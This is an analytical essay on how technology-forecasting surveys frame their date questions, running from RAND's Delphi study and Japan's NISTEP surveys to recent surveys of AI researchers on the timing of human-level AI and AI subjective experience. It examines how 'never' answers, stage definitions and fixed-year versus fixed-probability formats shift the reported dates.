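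The same thing can happen with household robots. Engineers who say that a robot is "ten years away" may mean ten years of properly funded work. If no company has started that work, families will have to wait longer than ten years to buy the robot, by an unknown amount, and they may never be able to buy it.

One respondent complained that the descriptions were so short and vague that most guesses about "effectiveness, feasibility and earliest date are very hard to interpret". The respondent added that people who agreed completely about technology and politics could still give answers at opposite ends of the range. Gordon and Helmer printed the complaint and conceded that perhaps a majority of their questions were ambiguous.

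### How certain the panels were

The ratio of 1.8 between the waits for the 90% and 50% years comes from the science, automation and space panels, and covers only events with a median 50% year no later than 2000. It usually lay between 1.6 and 2.0, which implies rather confident forecasts. If an event had the same chance of happening every year, the ratio would be 3.3. The panels seem to have thought of most inventions as scheduled projects that might be delayed, but not by much.

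Two features of the calculation make the panels look more certain than they may have been. It left out the most distant events, which respondents were most likely to doubt would ever happen. And the median of a group's 90% years can be a specific year even if a large minority answered "never", because the median depends only on the middle answer.

The panels' disagreements suggest that their members were too sure of themselves. On average, the quartile range of the 50% years ran from two thirds to five thirds of the wait until the median. For an event with a median thirty years away, the middle half of the answers would lie between 20 and 50 years, and the typical 90% year would be 54 years away. So a quarter of the panel would put the odds at no better than even until year 50 or later, while half would be 90% sure that the event would have happened by year 54. The two averages come from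 slightly different sets of events, but the contrast is too large for that to matter much.

### "Never" at the end of the scale

Gordon and Helmer plotted their results on a time scale that was regular up to 2020 and then increasingly compressed. The last mark stood for the year 3000 or "never". This let them rank "never" after every date and include it in the median and quartiles, which depend only on the order of the answers. To calculate a mean, they would have had to invent a number of years for "never".

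The method works well when most of the panel expects the event. The science panel's median for linking a human brain directly to a computer was 2020, with a quartile range from 1990 to "never". So a quarter of the panel expected the link to become more likely than not by 1990, and at least another quarter did not expect that at any time.

Results near the end of the scale are harder to use. The median for educating people by recording information directly on the brain was 2600, with quartiles of 1997 and "never". This median probably reflects a panel split almost evenly between people who gave a date and people who expected the technology never to come, since hardly anyone can have had reasons for choosing the 27th century over the 25th. Gordon and Helmer remarked that precise dates so far ahead had little meaning. For a military force on the Moon, the median was "never", although a quarter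 of the space panel gave it at least a 50% chance by 1999.

A "never" on this chart replaces the year by which a respondent thinks the event is 50% likely to have happened. It therefore covers someone who gives the event a 45% chance of ever happening as well as someone who gives it no chance. The study has no separate figure for the probability that the event never happens.

Even when the panel clearly expected non-adoption, the summary could omit this. In their description of the year 2000, Gordon and Helmer wrote that a universal language "will have evolved through automated communication", although most of the automation panel had expected it never to develop. Anyone who read only that passage would have mistaken a forecast of feasibility for one of adoption.

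### Whether Delphi results deserve trust

When Gordon and Helmer asked a question more than once, the panels' answers moved closer together, and the final quartile range was typically five eighths of the original. The range narrowed most in the science panel, to 60% of its original width, and least in the automation panel, to 73%.

In 1974 Sackman judged Delphi against professional standards for questionnaires and for experiments on people, and called it "unreliable and scientifically unvalidated". He thought that its apparent consensus came from group suggestion, that vague questions produced ambiguous results, and that surveyors had no consistent way of deciding who was an expert. He found that experts and laymen often gave indistinguishable answers. He advised governments and companies to drop the method until experiments had shown that it worked.

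The RAND study gives Sackman a good deal of support. Only respondents whose dates disagreed with the majority had to justify them in writing, so a busy expert could save time by moving towards the middle. Sackman also asked how surveyors should deal with people who drop out, and whether they should publish the full spread of answers and the first-round results. Both questions matter for a panel in which nearly half of the members answered only once, because a narrower range in the last round may mean either that people had learned from one another or that those with unusual views had left.

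Gordon and Helmer had anticipated some of these criticisms ten years earlier. They granted that feedback put social pressure on respondents, but thought the pressure was milder than in a meeting, where a good speaker or a famous colleague can sway the others. They also argued that governments would plan decades ahead in any case and would rely on somebody's intuition to do it. They thought Delphi's faults were at least as bad in the usual, less systematic ways of consulting experts. They accepted that they should have pressed harder for the reasons behind minority opinions and given the panels more chance to criticise those reasons.

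This defence answers only part of the charge, because a method can be better than a committee meeting and still be inaccurate. Gordon and Helmer did not claim that their predictions were reliable. But Sackman did not compare Delphi with its competitors either. He examined about 150 of several hundred studies, and he said he had suggested, but not proved, that most Delphi results were probably unreliable. His strongest point is that a surveyor cannot call a forecasting method valid without checking its answers against something outside the survey. Asking separately about first use, widespread use and "never" would meet his complaint about vague questions, but group pressure and a badly chosen panel could still distort the answers.

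One of Gordon and Helmer's panellists raised the separate problem that a published forecast can change what it predicts. For example, a forecast that half of all homes will soon have a robot might encourage hesitant families to buy one. It may then seem that no honest forecaster can state a probability, because stating it would make it wrong.

Gordon and Helmer argued that a forecast can be correct even if announcing it changes the probability of the event. Let f(x) be the probability of the event if the forecaster announces that its probability is x. The announcement is correct if f(x) = x. Suppose that, for the robots, f(x) is 20% plus half of x. Announcing 20% would raise the true probability to 30%, so the forecast would be too low. Announcing 60% would produce 50%, so the forecast would be too high. Announcing 40% would produce exactly 40%. As long as f changes smoothly, there is always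 at least one such figure. To find it, the forecaster must know how the public will react, and a respondent may still be tempted to choose the figure that will have the best effect.

### Japan's national surveys

Japan made the method a regular part of government. Cuhls (2016) notes that Delphi was meant mainly for judging when a technology would be realised, and that foresight has accompanied policy-making in Japan for fifty years. *生成AIや人工知能に関するデルファイ調査検索による科学技術予測の推移* (岸本 and 富澤, 2025), a study of how the surveys' forecasts changed, dates the first national Delphi survey to 1971. NISTEP repeats the survey every five years and added the results of the twelfth in 2025.

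In the older Japanese survey that Kuwahara and colleagues described, each topic specified a single stage, such as practical use or widespread use. The later surveys ask about technical and social realisation separately. For the eleventh survey, in 2019, seven committees with 74 members drew up 702 topics, and NISTEP asked when each would be realised in scientific and technological terms "somewhere in the world, including Japan". The respondent had to choose one of ten answers, which MEXT, the ministry to which NISTEP belongs, lists in full:

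- already realised
- 2025 or earlier
- 2026–2030
- 2031–2035
- 2036–2040
- 2041–2045
- 2046–2050
- 2051 or later
- will not be realised
- don't know

This list avoids several of the problems in the RAND study. It has separate answers for "2051 or later", "will not be realised" and "don't know", and another for people who think the event has already happened. However, it includes no statement of probability.

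Take a respondent from the earlier worked example, who sees a 20% chance that an event never happens and otherwise expects it with a median wait of 15 years. If this person filled in the form at the end of 2020, their beliefs would give each answer the following probability:

| Answer | Probability |
|---|---|
| 2025 or earlier | 16.5% |
| 2026–2030 | 13% |
| 2031–2035 | 10.5% |
| 2036–2040 | 8% |
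| 2041–2045 | 6.5% |
| 2046–2050 | 5% |
| 2051 or later | 20% |
| Will not be realised | 20% |

The respondent could defend at least five of these answers. The most likely five-year period is the first one. The median date is 2035 if the event happens at all, but the overall chance that it has happened doesn't reach 50% until early 2042. "2051 or later" and "will not be realised" are tied as the most likely answers. Without a rule for choosing, experts with identical beliefs could appear to disagree by decades, or about whether the technology will ever exist.

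Gordon and Helmer collected percentages like those in this table in their second round. In this one respect, their form collected more information from each respondent than its much larger Japanese successor, probably because it covered fewer topics. A respondent can divide 100 points for each of a few dozen items, but few would do so for the hundred or so topics in one field of a national survey and then repeat the task a few months later.

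Social realisation is the nearest Japanese counterpart to adoption. As Daye describes it, NISTEP asks when Japanese society will implement the innovation. The gap between the technical and social dates reflects more than the time a technology takes to spread, because the two questions differ in place as well as in stage. If a Korean company builds the first working household robot in 2030 and Japanese families adopt it in 2045, the 15-year gap includes the time the robot takes to reach Japan. A technology that Japanese firms develop first could have a shorter gap even if people accept it no faster.

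Comparing medians can also mislead, as one of the RAND results shows. Gordon and Helmer's war-prevention panel estimated the chance of a major war within ten years, first as things stood and then if governments vigorously pursued the measures that each respondent favoured. The median probability fell by 75%, but when Gordon and Helmer calculated each person's reduction, the median reduction was only 25%. Similarly, the gap between a survey's median technical date and its median social date may be quite different from the gap that a typical respondent expects. To find what a typical respondent expects, an analyst has to calculate the gap between each respondent's two answers.

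Changes between rounds are easier to interpret in NISTEP's surveys than in RAND's, because NISTEP asks the people who answered the first round the same questions in the second. In 2019, 6,697 people answered the first round and 5,352 the second, a loss of one fifth. A shift in the dates can therefore come from people who changed their minds or dropped out, but not from newcomers or new wording. This rules out newcomers and new wording as causes of the later dates that Yokoo and Koshiba found after repetition in the tenth survey, whereas both remain possible causes of the shift in Gordon and Helmer's dates for personality drugs. Repetition also narrowed the spread of dates for about half of the topics. Sackman's question about group suggestion applies to this result as much as to RAND's, since agreement among respondents doesn't show whether the date is right.

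His complaint about the choice of experts also applies to the 2019 survey, in a different form. RAND had few respondents, and about half of them worked for RAND. MEXT planned to start the 2019 survey with a core network of about 2,000 specialists, then approach about 80 learned societies and similar bodies, and finally publicise the survey through channels that included a database of about 130,000 researchers who had agreed to receive e-mail. This brings in many more points of view, but the respondents largely select themselves. Someone who works on a technology and believes in it may be more willing to spend an hour answering questions about its future than someone who gave it up as hopeless.

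The latest survey kept the general design. NISTEP's invitation to respondents, *第12回科学技術予測調査（デルファイ調査・第１回アンケート）へのご協力のお願い* (2024), describes a survey of about 836 topics in eight fields, with a horizon of 2055. The survey asked about each topic's importance, Japan's international advantage, the time of realisation and what Japan should do first to bring it about. The first round ran from 20 June to 31 July 2024, and the second was due in August and September.

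Surveys still have trouble with gradual change, sixty years after Gordon and Helmer admitted to handling it badly. 小岩井 (2026), a science journalist who reported on the results in March, lists the topics with the highest scores for importance. The top one is a higher rate of resource reuse in battery manufacturing. The topic's title, as he gives it, contains no figure, so a factory that raised its rate from 10% to 11% would satisfy it. Another topic near the top, a technology that detects an imminent breach in a river embankment and warns people, is much closer to a single event, but an expert would still have to decide whether one successful warning was enough or whether the system had to work on most rivers.

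Neither Gordon and Helmer's study nor NISTEP's surveys ask for the probabilities of first use, widespread use and non-adoption for the same technology. Gordon and Helmer attached probabilities to their dates but usually asked about only one stage of each technology, and "never" was the last point on the scale. NISTEP asks for a technical date and a social one, and in 2019 it gave "will not be realised" a separate box, but respondents can tick only one box per question. An expert who was sure that household robots would work, but saw a 30% chance that Japanese families would never want them, could not have recorded that belief on either form.

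## Surveys of artificial intelligence experts

Surveys of artificial intelligence (AI) researchers usually cover far fewer events than Japan's national surveys, so their designers can ask for several answers about each one. In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom asked for three dates for the arrival of an intelligent machine, with a "never" box beside each. Later surveyors defined the machine differently and asked about other stages of its development. Two groups also asked for a probability that shows how much respondents doubt that such a machine will ever exist.

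### A "never" box at three levels

Müller and Bostrom invited 549 people and received 170 responses. The invitees were participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, participants in two conferences on artificial general intelligence, members of a Greek professional association and the hundred most cited authors in the field. Müller and Bostrom avoided the term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), the usual name for a machine with broadly human abilities, because it would have associated their questionnaire with a particular camp. They coined "high-level machine intelligence" for a machine that could work in most human professions and do the job no worse than an ordinary person.

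Looking back, they thought they should have defined "most". A machine that could do thousands of specialised jobs, but could not cook, clean, sell or drive, might be able to work in most professions without being able to do the jobs that most workers hold.

The median years were 2022 for a 10% probability, 2040 for 50% and 2075 for 90%. Müller and Bostrom left "never" answers out of their averages. The share of respondents who ticked "never" rose from 1.2% at the 10% level to 4.1% at 50% and 16.5% at 90%.

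The share of respondents who ticked "never" rises with the probability level because a probability curve may pass 10% and 50% but level off before 90%. Someone who sees an 85% chance that the machine will exist some day should still tick "never" at 90%, so it would be wrong to report that one expert in six considers such machines impossible. Even the two people who ticked "never" at 10% may have allowed for a chance of 5% or 9%, so the answers don't show that any respondent thought the machine strictly impossible.

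Some respondents may also have ticked "never" because of the wording. Müller and Bostrom asked by what year respondents "would see" each probability, which some could read as the year in which they themselves would become 90% confident. A respondent who distrusts all long-range forecasts might then tick "never" without having any special doubt about the machine.

People who reject the whole idea may not have answered. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a critic of AI, refused to take part and called the questionnaire biased. Müller and Bostrom then pressed 28 people who had not replied and got three more responses. Two gave earlier dates than their group's median and one gave later dates. Müller and Bostrom found no support for the worry that sceptics had stayed away, but admitted that the sample was very small. The firmest sceptics are also the least likely to respond to a reminder, so these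 three answers can hardly settle the matter. Enthusiasts were well represented. Participants in the AGI conferences gave 72 of the 170 answers, and their median 50% year was 2040, compared with 2048 to 2050 in the other three groups.

### Feasible, or achieved and made public

The date experts give for "human-level" AI depends heavily on what the machine has to do. Müller and Bostrom describe an earlier survey by Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel, who asked 21 participants in a 2009 conference about three achievements that could each count as human-level. The participants put the chance at 50% by 2030 for passing a school exam for nine-year-olds, by 2040 for passing a Turing test (in which a machine has to pass for a person in conversation), and by 2045 for research worthy of a Nobel prize.

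AI Impacts, a research project that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, set a stricter standard than Müller and Bostrom. It also used the term "high-level machine intelligence", but required that unaided machines be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. A machine that did most jobs at a hundred times the cost of a person would meet Müller and Bostrom's definition but not AI Impacts'. Respondents to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) had to consider feasibility, not adoption. The cost condition brings the arrival of such machines closer to their adoption, because a firm is more likely to buy a machine that saves money, but they can still arrive while every workplace continues to use human staff.

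The 2016 survey also asked about narrower milestones and defined feasibility for them more exactly. A milestone counted as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could choose to reach it and do so in less than a year. In a 2019 survey reported in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues repeated many of these questions but asked when each milestone would be "achieved and made public", because they wanted an event that people could later check. For the general machine, they asked instead when it would exist.

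One of the milestones is a system that can assemble any LEGO set. In one survey, the system is feasible once a leading laboratory could build it within a year, even if no laboratory tries, so this date can come before the invention. In Zhang and colleagues' survey, the milestone is reached once a laboratory has built the system and publicly announced it. First use comes when, for example, a toy shop uses one to make its window displays, and widespread use comes when most toy shops have one. Both surveys therefore ask about stages before first use, and the time from either stage to widespread use is unknown.

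The probability of "never" also depends on which stage a survey asks about. The LEGO milestone may become feasible but never be achieved in public if no laboratory thinks it worth attempting, or if one succeeds and keeps the system secret.

Zhang and colleagues compared the surveys using the order of the two stages. A milestone can only become public once it is feasible, so the 2019 question was about the later event. If the 2019 survey still gave an earlier date, they argued, researchers' beliefs must have changed. A later date may only reflect the expected wait between the two stages. Thirteen of the 18 shared milestones had earlier dates in the 2019 survey. For example, the 50% year for an AI-written *New York Times* bestseller moved from 2059 to 2034. The date for beating the best people at the video game Angry Birds moved from 2020 to 2022, which could reflect either a change in beliefs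 or the harder milestone in the 2019 question.

The argument about order holds when one person answers both questions, but Zhang and colleagues compared two different groups of people. They had an average of about 37 forecasts per milestone in 2019, and whether the differences were statistically significant depended on the test they used. A shift of 25 years is good evidence that opinion had changed, but a shift of two or three years in either direction is not.

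Zhang and colleagues also changed the definition of the general machine. They asked most of their 2019 respondents when machines would collectively be able to perform more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. The combined forecast gave this a 50% chance by 2060. They also gave the old definition, "every task better and more cheaply", to people who had answered in 2016, so that a new definition could not explain any change in their answers. For the 49 whose answers they could match, the 50% year moved from 2062 to 2076. This change was not statistically significant, but it suggests that the near-identical 50% years for the two full samples (2058 and 2060) may hide some change in forecasts.

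Zhang and colleagues gave some respondents fixed-year questions, for 10, 20 and 50 years ahead (40 for the respondents from 2016), and others fixed-probability questions, for 10%, 50% and 90%. By their description, neither form asked for the chance that the machine never comes, so the answers don't separate a late arrival from no arrival. The curves they fitted to the answers assume that the machine will come eventually, though they acknowledged that respondents may see some chance that it won't.

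### The 2042 date from AI Impacts

*Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* is the latest survey in the AI Impacts series. Respondents answered in December 2024, and AI Impacts published the results in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the survey, gives 2042 as the year by which the forecast chance of machines being able to do every task better and more cheaply than people reaches 50%. The same report gives 2061 for the 2016 survey, 2059 for 2022 and 2047 for 2023. The wait until the 50% year fell from 45 years in the 2016 survey to 18 in the 2024 survey.

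This date concerns what machines could do, not what people will use them for. The question, like Müller and Bostrom's, assumes that science continues without major disruption, so the series also leaves out some ways progress might stop. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), which reports the 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, states this condition with its headline result. When AI Impacts asked other respondents about the automation of every occupation, the 50% year was 2098, so the headline result also depends on how the question describes the work.

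AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at six leading venues in 2023, and about 10% responded. Portfolio reports that staff of the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at such venues. The answers were more than 18 months old when they were published. The estimate of 2042 reflects opinion at the end of 2024, before respondents had seen any AI system from 2025 or 2026.

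### Asking for the chance of "never" directly

In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) asked about the existence of an AI system with subjective experience, which they defined as the ability to experience the world from a single point of view, including perceiving things and feeling pleasure or pain. In May 2024 they surveyed 582 researchers who had published in leading AI venues and 825 American adults chosen to represent the national population.

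Some respondents gave the probability that such a system existed already, would exist by 2034 and would exist by 2100. Others received the fixed-probability form and gave years for 10%, 50% and 90%. Dreksler and colleagues also asked directly for the probability that AI systems would never have subjective experience. The answers in percentages were as follows:

| Event | Researchers, median | Researchers, mean | Public, median | Public, mean |
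|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exists in 2024 | 1% | 12% | 5% | 16% |
| Exists by 2034 | 25% | 34% | 30% | 36% |
| Exists by 2100 | 70% | 61% | 60% | 58% |
| Never exists | 10% | 29% | 25% | 37% |

The researchers' mean probability for "never" is nearly three times their median because a minority were very doubtful. Half of the researchers gave "never" a probability of 10% or less, so the other half must have averaged at least 47% to produce a mean of 29%. Müller and Bostrom's survey could not have shown this because its "never" boxes covered broad bands of probability.

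The figures also allow a rough estimate of how much of "not by then" means "never", which Zhang and colleagues' forms left open. On average, researchers saw a 39% chance that no such system would exist by 2100 and a 29% chance that none ever would. "Never" therefore accounted for about three quarters of the 39%, and the remaining 10 percentage points were the chance of a date after 2100. For the public, the averages were 42% and 37%. The calculation has to use means, not medians, and it assumes that the people who received the fixed-year questions held similar views on "never" to everyone else.

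Respondents to the fixed-probability form could not answer "never". The researchers' median years for 10%, 50% and 90% probability were 2030, 2050 and 2100, and the public's were 2030, 2050 and 2075. Dreksler and colleagues warned that the missing option may have made these dates earlier and less reliable. The public's answers on "never" support this warning. At least half of the public put the chance of "never" at 25% or more, which leaves at most a 75% chance that the event ever happens, so no year could be 90% likely for them. If the people who received this form thought like the rest of the public, many of them must have either assumed the event would happen or contradicted their own view of "never".

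A numerical estimate doesn't show why a respondent doubts the event. One respondent might think that no computer could ever feel anything, while another might think it possible but expect developers to avoid building such a system or governments to forbid it. Dreksler and colleagues asked separately whether developers should never choose to build one, and 41% of the public agreed, compared with 17% of the researchers. The public was also more doubtful that such systems would ever exist. This could be because people who dislike the idea expect society to reject it, but the group averages don't show whether the same people gave both answers.

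This event is also unusually hard to check. The median respondent in both groups saw only a 60% chance that, if such a system came to exist, people would be able to tell. Someone who also put the chance of "never" at 10% would therefore see a 54% chance (90% of 60%) that the event would happen and people could recognise it. Dreksler and colleagues asked when such a system would exist, but people might not be able to confirm its existence until much later, if ever.

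### A probability and then a year

The Forecasting Research Institute, an American organisation, runs a regular survey called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a group of 339 experts that includes computer scientists, economists, staff of AI companies and policy specialists. The survey also includes members of the public and "superforecasters", people who have made unusually accurate predictions in forecasting tournaments.

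In the eighth wave, from 20 April to 11 May 2026, panelists first gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of LEAP panelists would agree that AGI exists. They then gave the year they expected this, assuming it would happen before 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert put the probability at 80%. The experts' median year, under that assumption, was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' medians were 80% and 2047.

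The definition requires the system to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation. Running it may cost at most five times as much as the equivalent human labour. It must also be commercially available, so the event comes later than feasibility or a laboratory's announcement. The definition doesn't require adoption, since a product can be on sale and have hardly any customers, as this one might if it cost five times as much as a person.

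Under a looser definition, some researchers think that AGI already exists. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian news report, describes an October 2026 poll of 103 AI researchers by the publication Cybernews. The poll defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. Of the respondents, 22.3% said that it already existed and 3.9% said that nobody could build it. This poll and LEAP asked about very different systems, which a headline that says only "AGI" would not show. The definition may not explain the whole gap in results, however, because the Cybernews sample is small and its respondents differ from LEAP's.

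For a person who gave exactly the median answers, 2050 would be a conditional date. Their unconditional median would be the year in which the conditional curve reaches 62.5%, because 80% of 62.5% is 50%. That is halfway between the 50% they gave for 2050 and the 75% they gave for 2065, so a straight line between those points puts the unconditional median at about 2057.

| By the end of | If it happens before 2100 | With no assumption |
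|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| about 2057 | 62.5% | 50% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2099 | 100% | 80% |

A person with these answers gives the event a less than 50% chance of happening by 2050. A headline such as "experts expect AGI by 2050" leaves out the condition and puts this person's even-odds date about seven years too early.

The calculation works for one person but not for the panel's medians, because the person with the middle probability may not be the person with the middle year. In a hypothetical panel of three, A gives the event a 95% chance of happening before 2100 and a conditional median of 2035, B gives 80% and 2080, and C gives 40% and 2050. The panel's medians are 80% and 2050, the same as LEAP's. A's unconditional median is soon after 2035, B's is between 2080 and 2100, and C has none before 2100, so the middle one is B's.

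Suppose instead that A gives 95% and 2050, B gives 80% and 2030, and C gives 60% and 2070. The published medians don't change. But if B's unconditional median falls in the 2030s, the middle of the three unconditional medians is now A's, just after 2050. The same published medians can therefore go with typical even-odds dates more than thirty years apart. To find the actual date, an analyst has to calculate each panelist's unconditional median first and then take the middle one.

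The other 20% is the chance that AGI does not come by 2100, which includes both the chance that it comes later, such as in 2130, and the chance that it never comes. If the person in the example divided the 20% equally between "later" and "never", their median assuming AGI comes eventually would be about 2054, between the other two medians. Answers to LEAP's question don't show how anyone would divide it. The researchers surveyed by Dreksler and colleagues attributed about three quarters of their doubt about this century to "never", but their answers were about consciousness, and nothing suggests that the same proportion holds for commercial software.

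The 20% also includes cases in which AGI exists but most panelists deny it. A panelist may be nearly certain that AGI will arrive and still expect colleagues to argue over the definition for decades. The rule's advantage is that a vote can settle the question without tests in every occupation. But *Introducing LEAP the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* describes the project as a three-year survey, so respondents have to imagine a vote that may not happen until long after the panel has ended, if it happens at all.

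An earlier LEAP question asked for a forecast of opinions, which readers can easily mistake for a forecast of events. Panelists estimated what share of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose each description of AI progress: slow, moderate or rapid. Murphy and colleagues reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of the rapid scenario. But someone who expects 23% of colleagues to choose "rapid" may personally think rapid progress almost impossible. According to a comment published with *Introducing LEAP*, the Institute revised its wording after critics pointed this out.

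### Adoption as a level in a given year

LEAP's adoption questions fix a year and ask how far use will have spread by then. Murphy and colleagues report that the median expert expects that by 2030 generative AI will assist with 18% of American work hours and autonomous vehicles will provide 20% of ride-hailing trips. The median expert also expects 15% of adults to use AI for companionship or emotional support at least once a day by 2030, and 30% by 2040.

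When surveyors ask how much a technology will be used in a given year, they don't have to decide in advance what "widespread" means. Panelists gave one level of use that they thought had a 75% chance of being exceeded in 2030 and another that had a 50% chance. For the share of work hours assisted by AI, the median answers were 9% and 18%. A reader who regards a tenth of work hours as widespread use can therefore estimate that a panelist with these median answers would give it a probability a little under 75%. A reader who sets the threshold at half of work hours can tell only that such a panelist would think widespread use by 2030 less likely than not.

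Converting a level to a date is also complicated because the level can fall. If AI assistance reached 20% of work hours in 2028 and dropped to 15% in 2030, it would have passed an 18% threshold by 2030 but would be below it that year. The probability of having passed a threshold by 2030 is therefore at least as high as the probability of being above it in 2030. LEAP's figures give only the second probability.

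Current use is also difficult to measure. Murphy and colleagues told panelists that AI assisted with 2% of work hours in late 2024, a figure taken from an early version of an economics paper. A later version gave a range from 1.6% to 6.6%, and Murphy and colleagues now use the midpoint, 4.1%. The forecast of 18% is nine times the figure that panelists saw, but only about 4.4 times the revised one. Some panelists might have given a higher forecast if they had known the revised figure. A survey that asked when use would reach 18% would have had the same problem, because the answer depends on how high respondents think use already is.

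Murphy and colleagues could also separate disagreement between experts from each expert's own uncertainty, because each expert gave several points on a probability curve. Across the questions that allowed this, disagreement accounted for 51% of the variation in the forecasts and individual uncertainty for 49%.

On one measure of capability, LEAP has asked for a date as well as a level. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the longest software tasks a system can complete with at least an 80% success rate, based on how long the tasks take a skilled person. In the eighth wave, the median expert gave 2030 as the year by which reaching eight hours was 50% likely, and expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. For companionship, Murphy and colleagues report levels for 2030 and 2040 but no date for any threshold. An expert who forecasts that 30% of adults will use AI for companionship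 every day in 2040 might expect the share to reach half in 2055 or never, and would give the same answers in either case.

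## Experiments that vary how the date question is asked

Two surveys that report different dates usually differ in their respondents, year and definitions as well as their questions. An experiment isolates the effect of the question by giving different wordings to randomly chosen groups within one survey. Surveys of AI researchers have included such experiments since 2016. The experiments have mainly tested whether answers change when respondents are asked for a year rather than a probability, or about every task rather than every occupation.

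### Naming the year or naming the probability

Fixed-year and fixed-probability questions ask for points on the same curve, so randomly chosen groups should produce about the same average curve whichever form they receive.

Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, tested this in the first AI Impacts survey, which 352 researchers answered in 2016. Half of the respondents received each form, according to Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee in *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019). Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's three answers and used it to compare how many years the two groups expected to pass before there was a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. The fixed-probability group's waits were about 29% shorter, after allowing for differences in region, seniority, gender and citations. The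 95% confidence interval runs from 1% to 49%, so the direction of the effect is much more certain than its size.

Zhang and colleagues found a larger difference among 289 researchers in 2019. They estimated an effect of −0.57 on the natural logarithm of the wait. Since e to the power −0.57 is about 0.57, the fixed-probability group's waits were about 57% as long as the others', or 43% shorter. The paper mistakenly reports them as "57% shorter". Zhang and colleagues warn that none of the significant results in this analysis would survive a correction for the number of variables they tested. That warning seems less serious for the question format than for the other variables, because they assigned the format at random and the 2016 survey had already found an effect in the same direction.

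Fixed-year questions again produced later dates in the 2022 survey. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, which covers the 2023 survey and its much larger sample, reports a wait of 34 years for the fixed-year group and 17 years for the fixed-probability group.

| Survey | People in the analysis | Fixed-probability wait compared with fixed-year wait |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2016 | up to 352 researchers | about 29% shorter |
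| Zhang and colleagues, 2019 | 289 researchers | about 43% shorter |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | 1,714 researchers | 50% shorter |
| Dreksler and colleagues, 2024 | up to 582 researchers and 825 members of the public | no significant difference |

In the last survey, Dreksler and colleagues randomised the same two forms for a different event, the existence of an AI system with subjective experience, and found almost no difference between the 50% dates (p = 0.88). So the effect is well supported for machines that can do all human work, but it doesn't appear for every event.

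A 17-year gap is larger than the change that drew most attention in the 2023 results, a 13-year move toward an earlier combined date since the 2022 survey. The format can't explain that change, because AI Impacts used both forms in both years and gave them equal weight. Even the fixed-year questions alone gave a wait of 34 years in 2023, shorter than the combined wait of 37 years in 2022. The format could, however, distort a comparison between AI Impacts' dates and those from a survey that used only one form. Müller and Bostrom used only fixed-probability questions, so their 50% date of 2040 would probably have been later if they had named years and asked for probabilities.

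Nobody knows which form gives more accurate dates. Grace and colleagues found no clear guidance in earlier research on forecasting, so they averaged the two, and AI Impacts has continued to do so. In the 2023 survey, the average was 2047, between roughly 2040 and 2057. If one of the forms is badly biased, the average has half of that bias.

### Researchers who answered twice

The 49 people whose 2016 and 2019 answers Zhang and colleagues could match each received the same form both times. Their median answers, before any curve-fitting, were as follows:

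| Form | Question | 2016 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-probability (27 people) | Wait until a 10% chance | 17 years | 20 years |
| | Wait until a 50% chance | 47 years | 40 years |
| | Wait until a 90% chance | 97 years | 100 years |
| Fixed-year (22 people) | Chance within 10 years | 2% | 1% |
| | Chance within 20 years | 10% | 4% |
| | Chance within 40 years | 22% | 10% |

In 2019, respondents who had to name a year gave a median of 40 years for a 50% chance. Those who had to name a probability gave a median of 10% for the chance within 40 years. One group had 27 people and the other had 22, so some of this difference may be luck, since the group naming probabilities may have included more sceptics.

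Differences between people are less likely to explain the change over time, because each person is compared with their own earlier answers. The 22 people in the fixed-year group, who answered in probabilities, became significantly more doubtful between 2016 and 2019 (p = 0.03), while the fixed-probability group hardly changed (p = 0.86). The move from 2062 to 2076 in the two groups' combined 50% date therefore came mainly from the fixed-year group. If the survey had used only the fixed-probability form, it would have shown almost no shift.

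### Possible reasons for the difference

Curve-fitting may contribute to the gap, but it can't be the only cause, because the medians in the table above involve no fitted curve and differ more than the fitted dates do. Fitting matters because the fixed-year questions about machine intelligence looked at most 40 years ahead in the AI Impacts surveys and 50 years ahead for Zhang and colleagues' main sample. If someone gives a 15% chance by then, the analyst has to extrapolate the 50% date from a fitted curve.

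The two question forms may also produce different dates because they handle the chance of "never" differently. A fixed-year question lets someone who doubts the machine will ever exist give low probabilities for every year. A fixed-probability question asks when the machine will exist with 50% probability, which invites the respondent to assume that it will exist. If respondents accept that assumption, their fixed-probability answers are conditional on the machine existing at some point, while their fixed-year answers are not.

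The exponential curve from the earlier worked example shows how large the effect could be. Someone who ignores a 20% chance of "never" gives a 50% date that is 29% too close, the same difference that Grace and colleagues found. Ignoring a 29% chance would produce the difference in the 2019 survey, and ignoring a 33% chance would produce the halving in 2023. A researcher could reasonably assign any of these probabilities to "never".

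Two pieces of evidence suggest that this is not the whole explanation. One is the 2019 answers from people who answered twice. At 20 years, the groups' medians correspond to chances of 10% and 4%, and at 40 years to 50% and 10%. If "never" alone explained this, the fixed-year group would have to give "never" a probability of 60% to account for the 20-year medians and 80% to account for the 40-year medians. Both figures are implausibly high, and they are inconsistent with each other.

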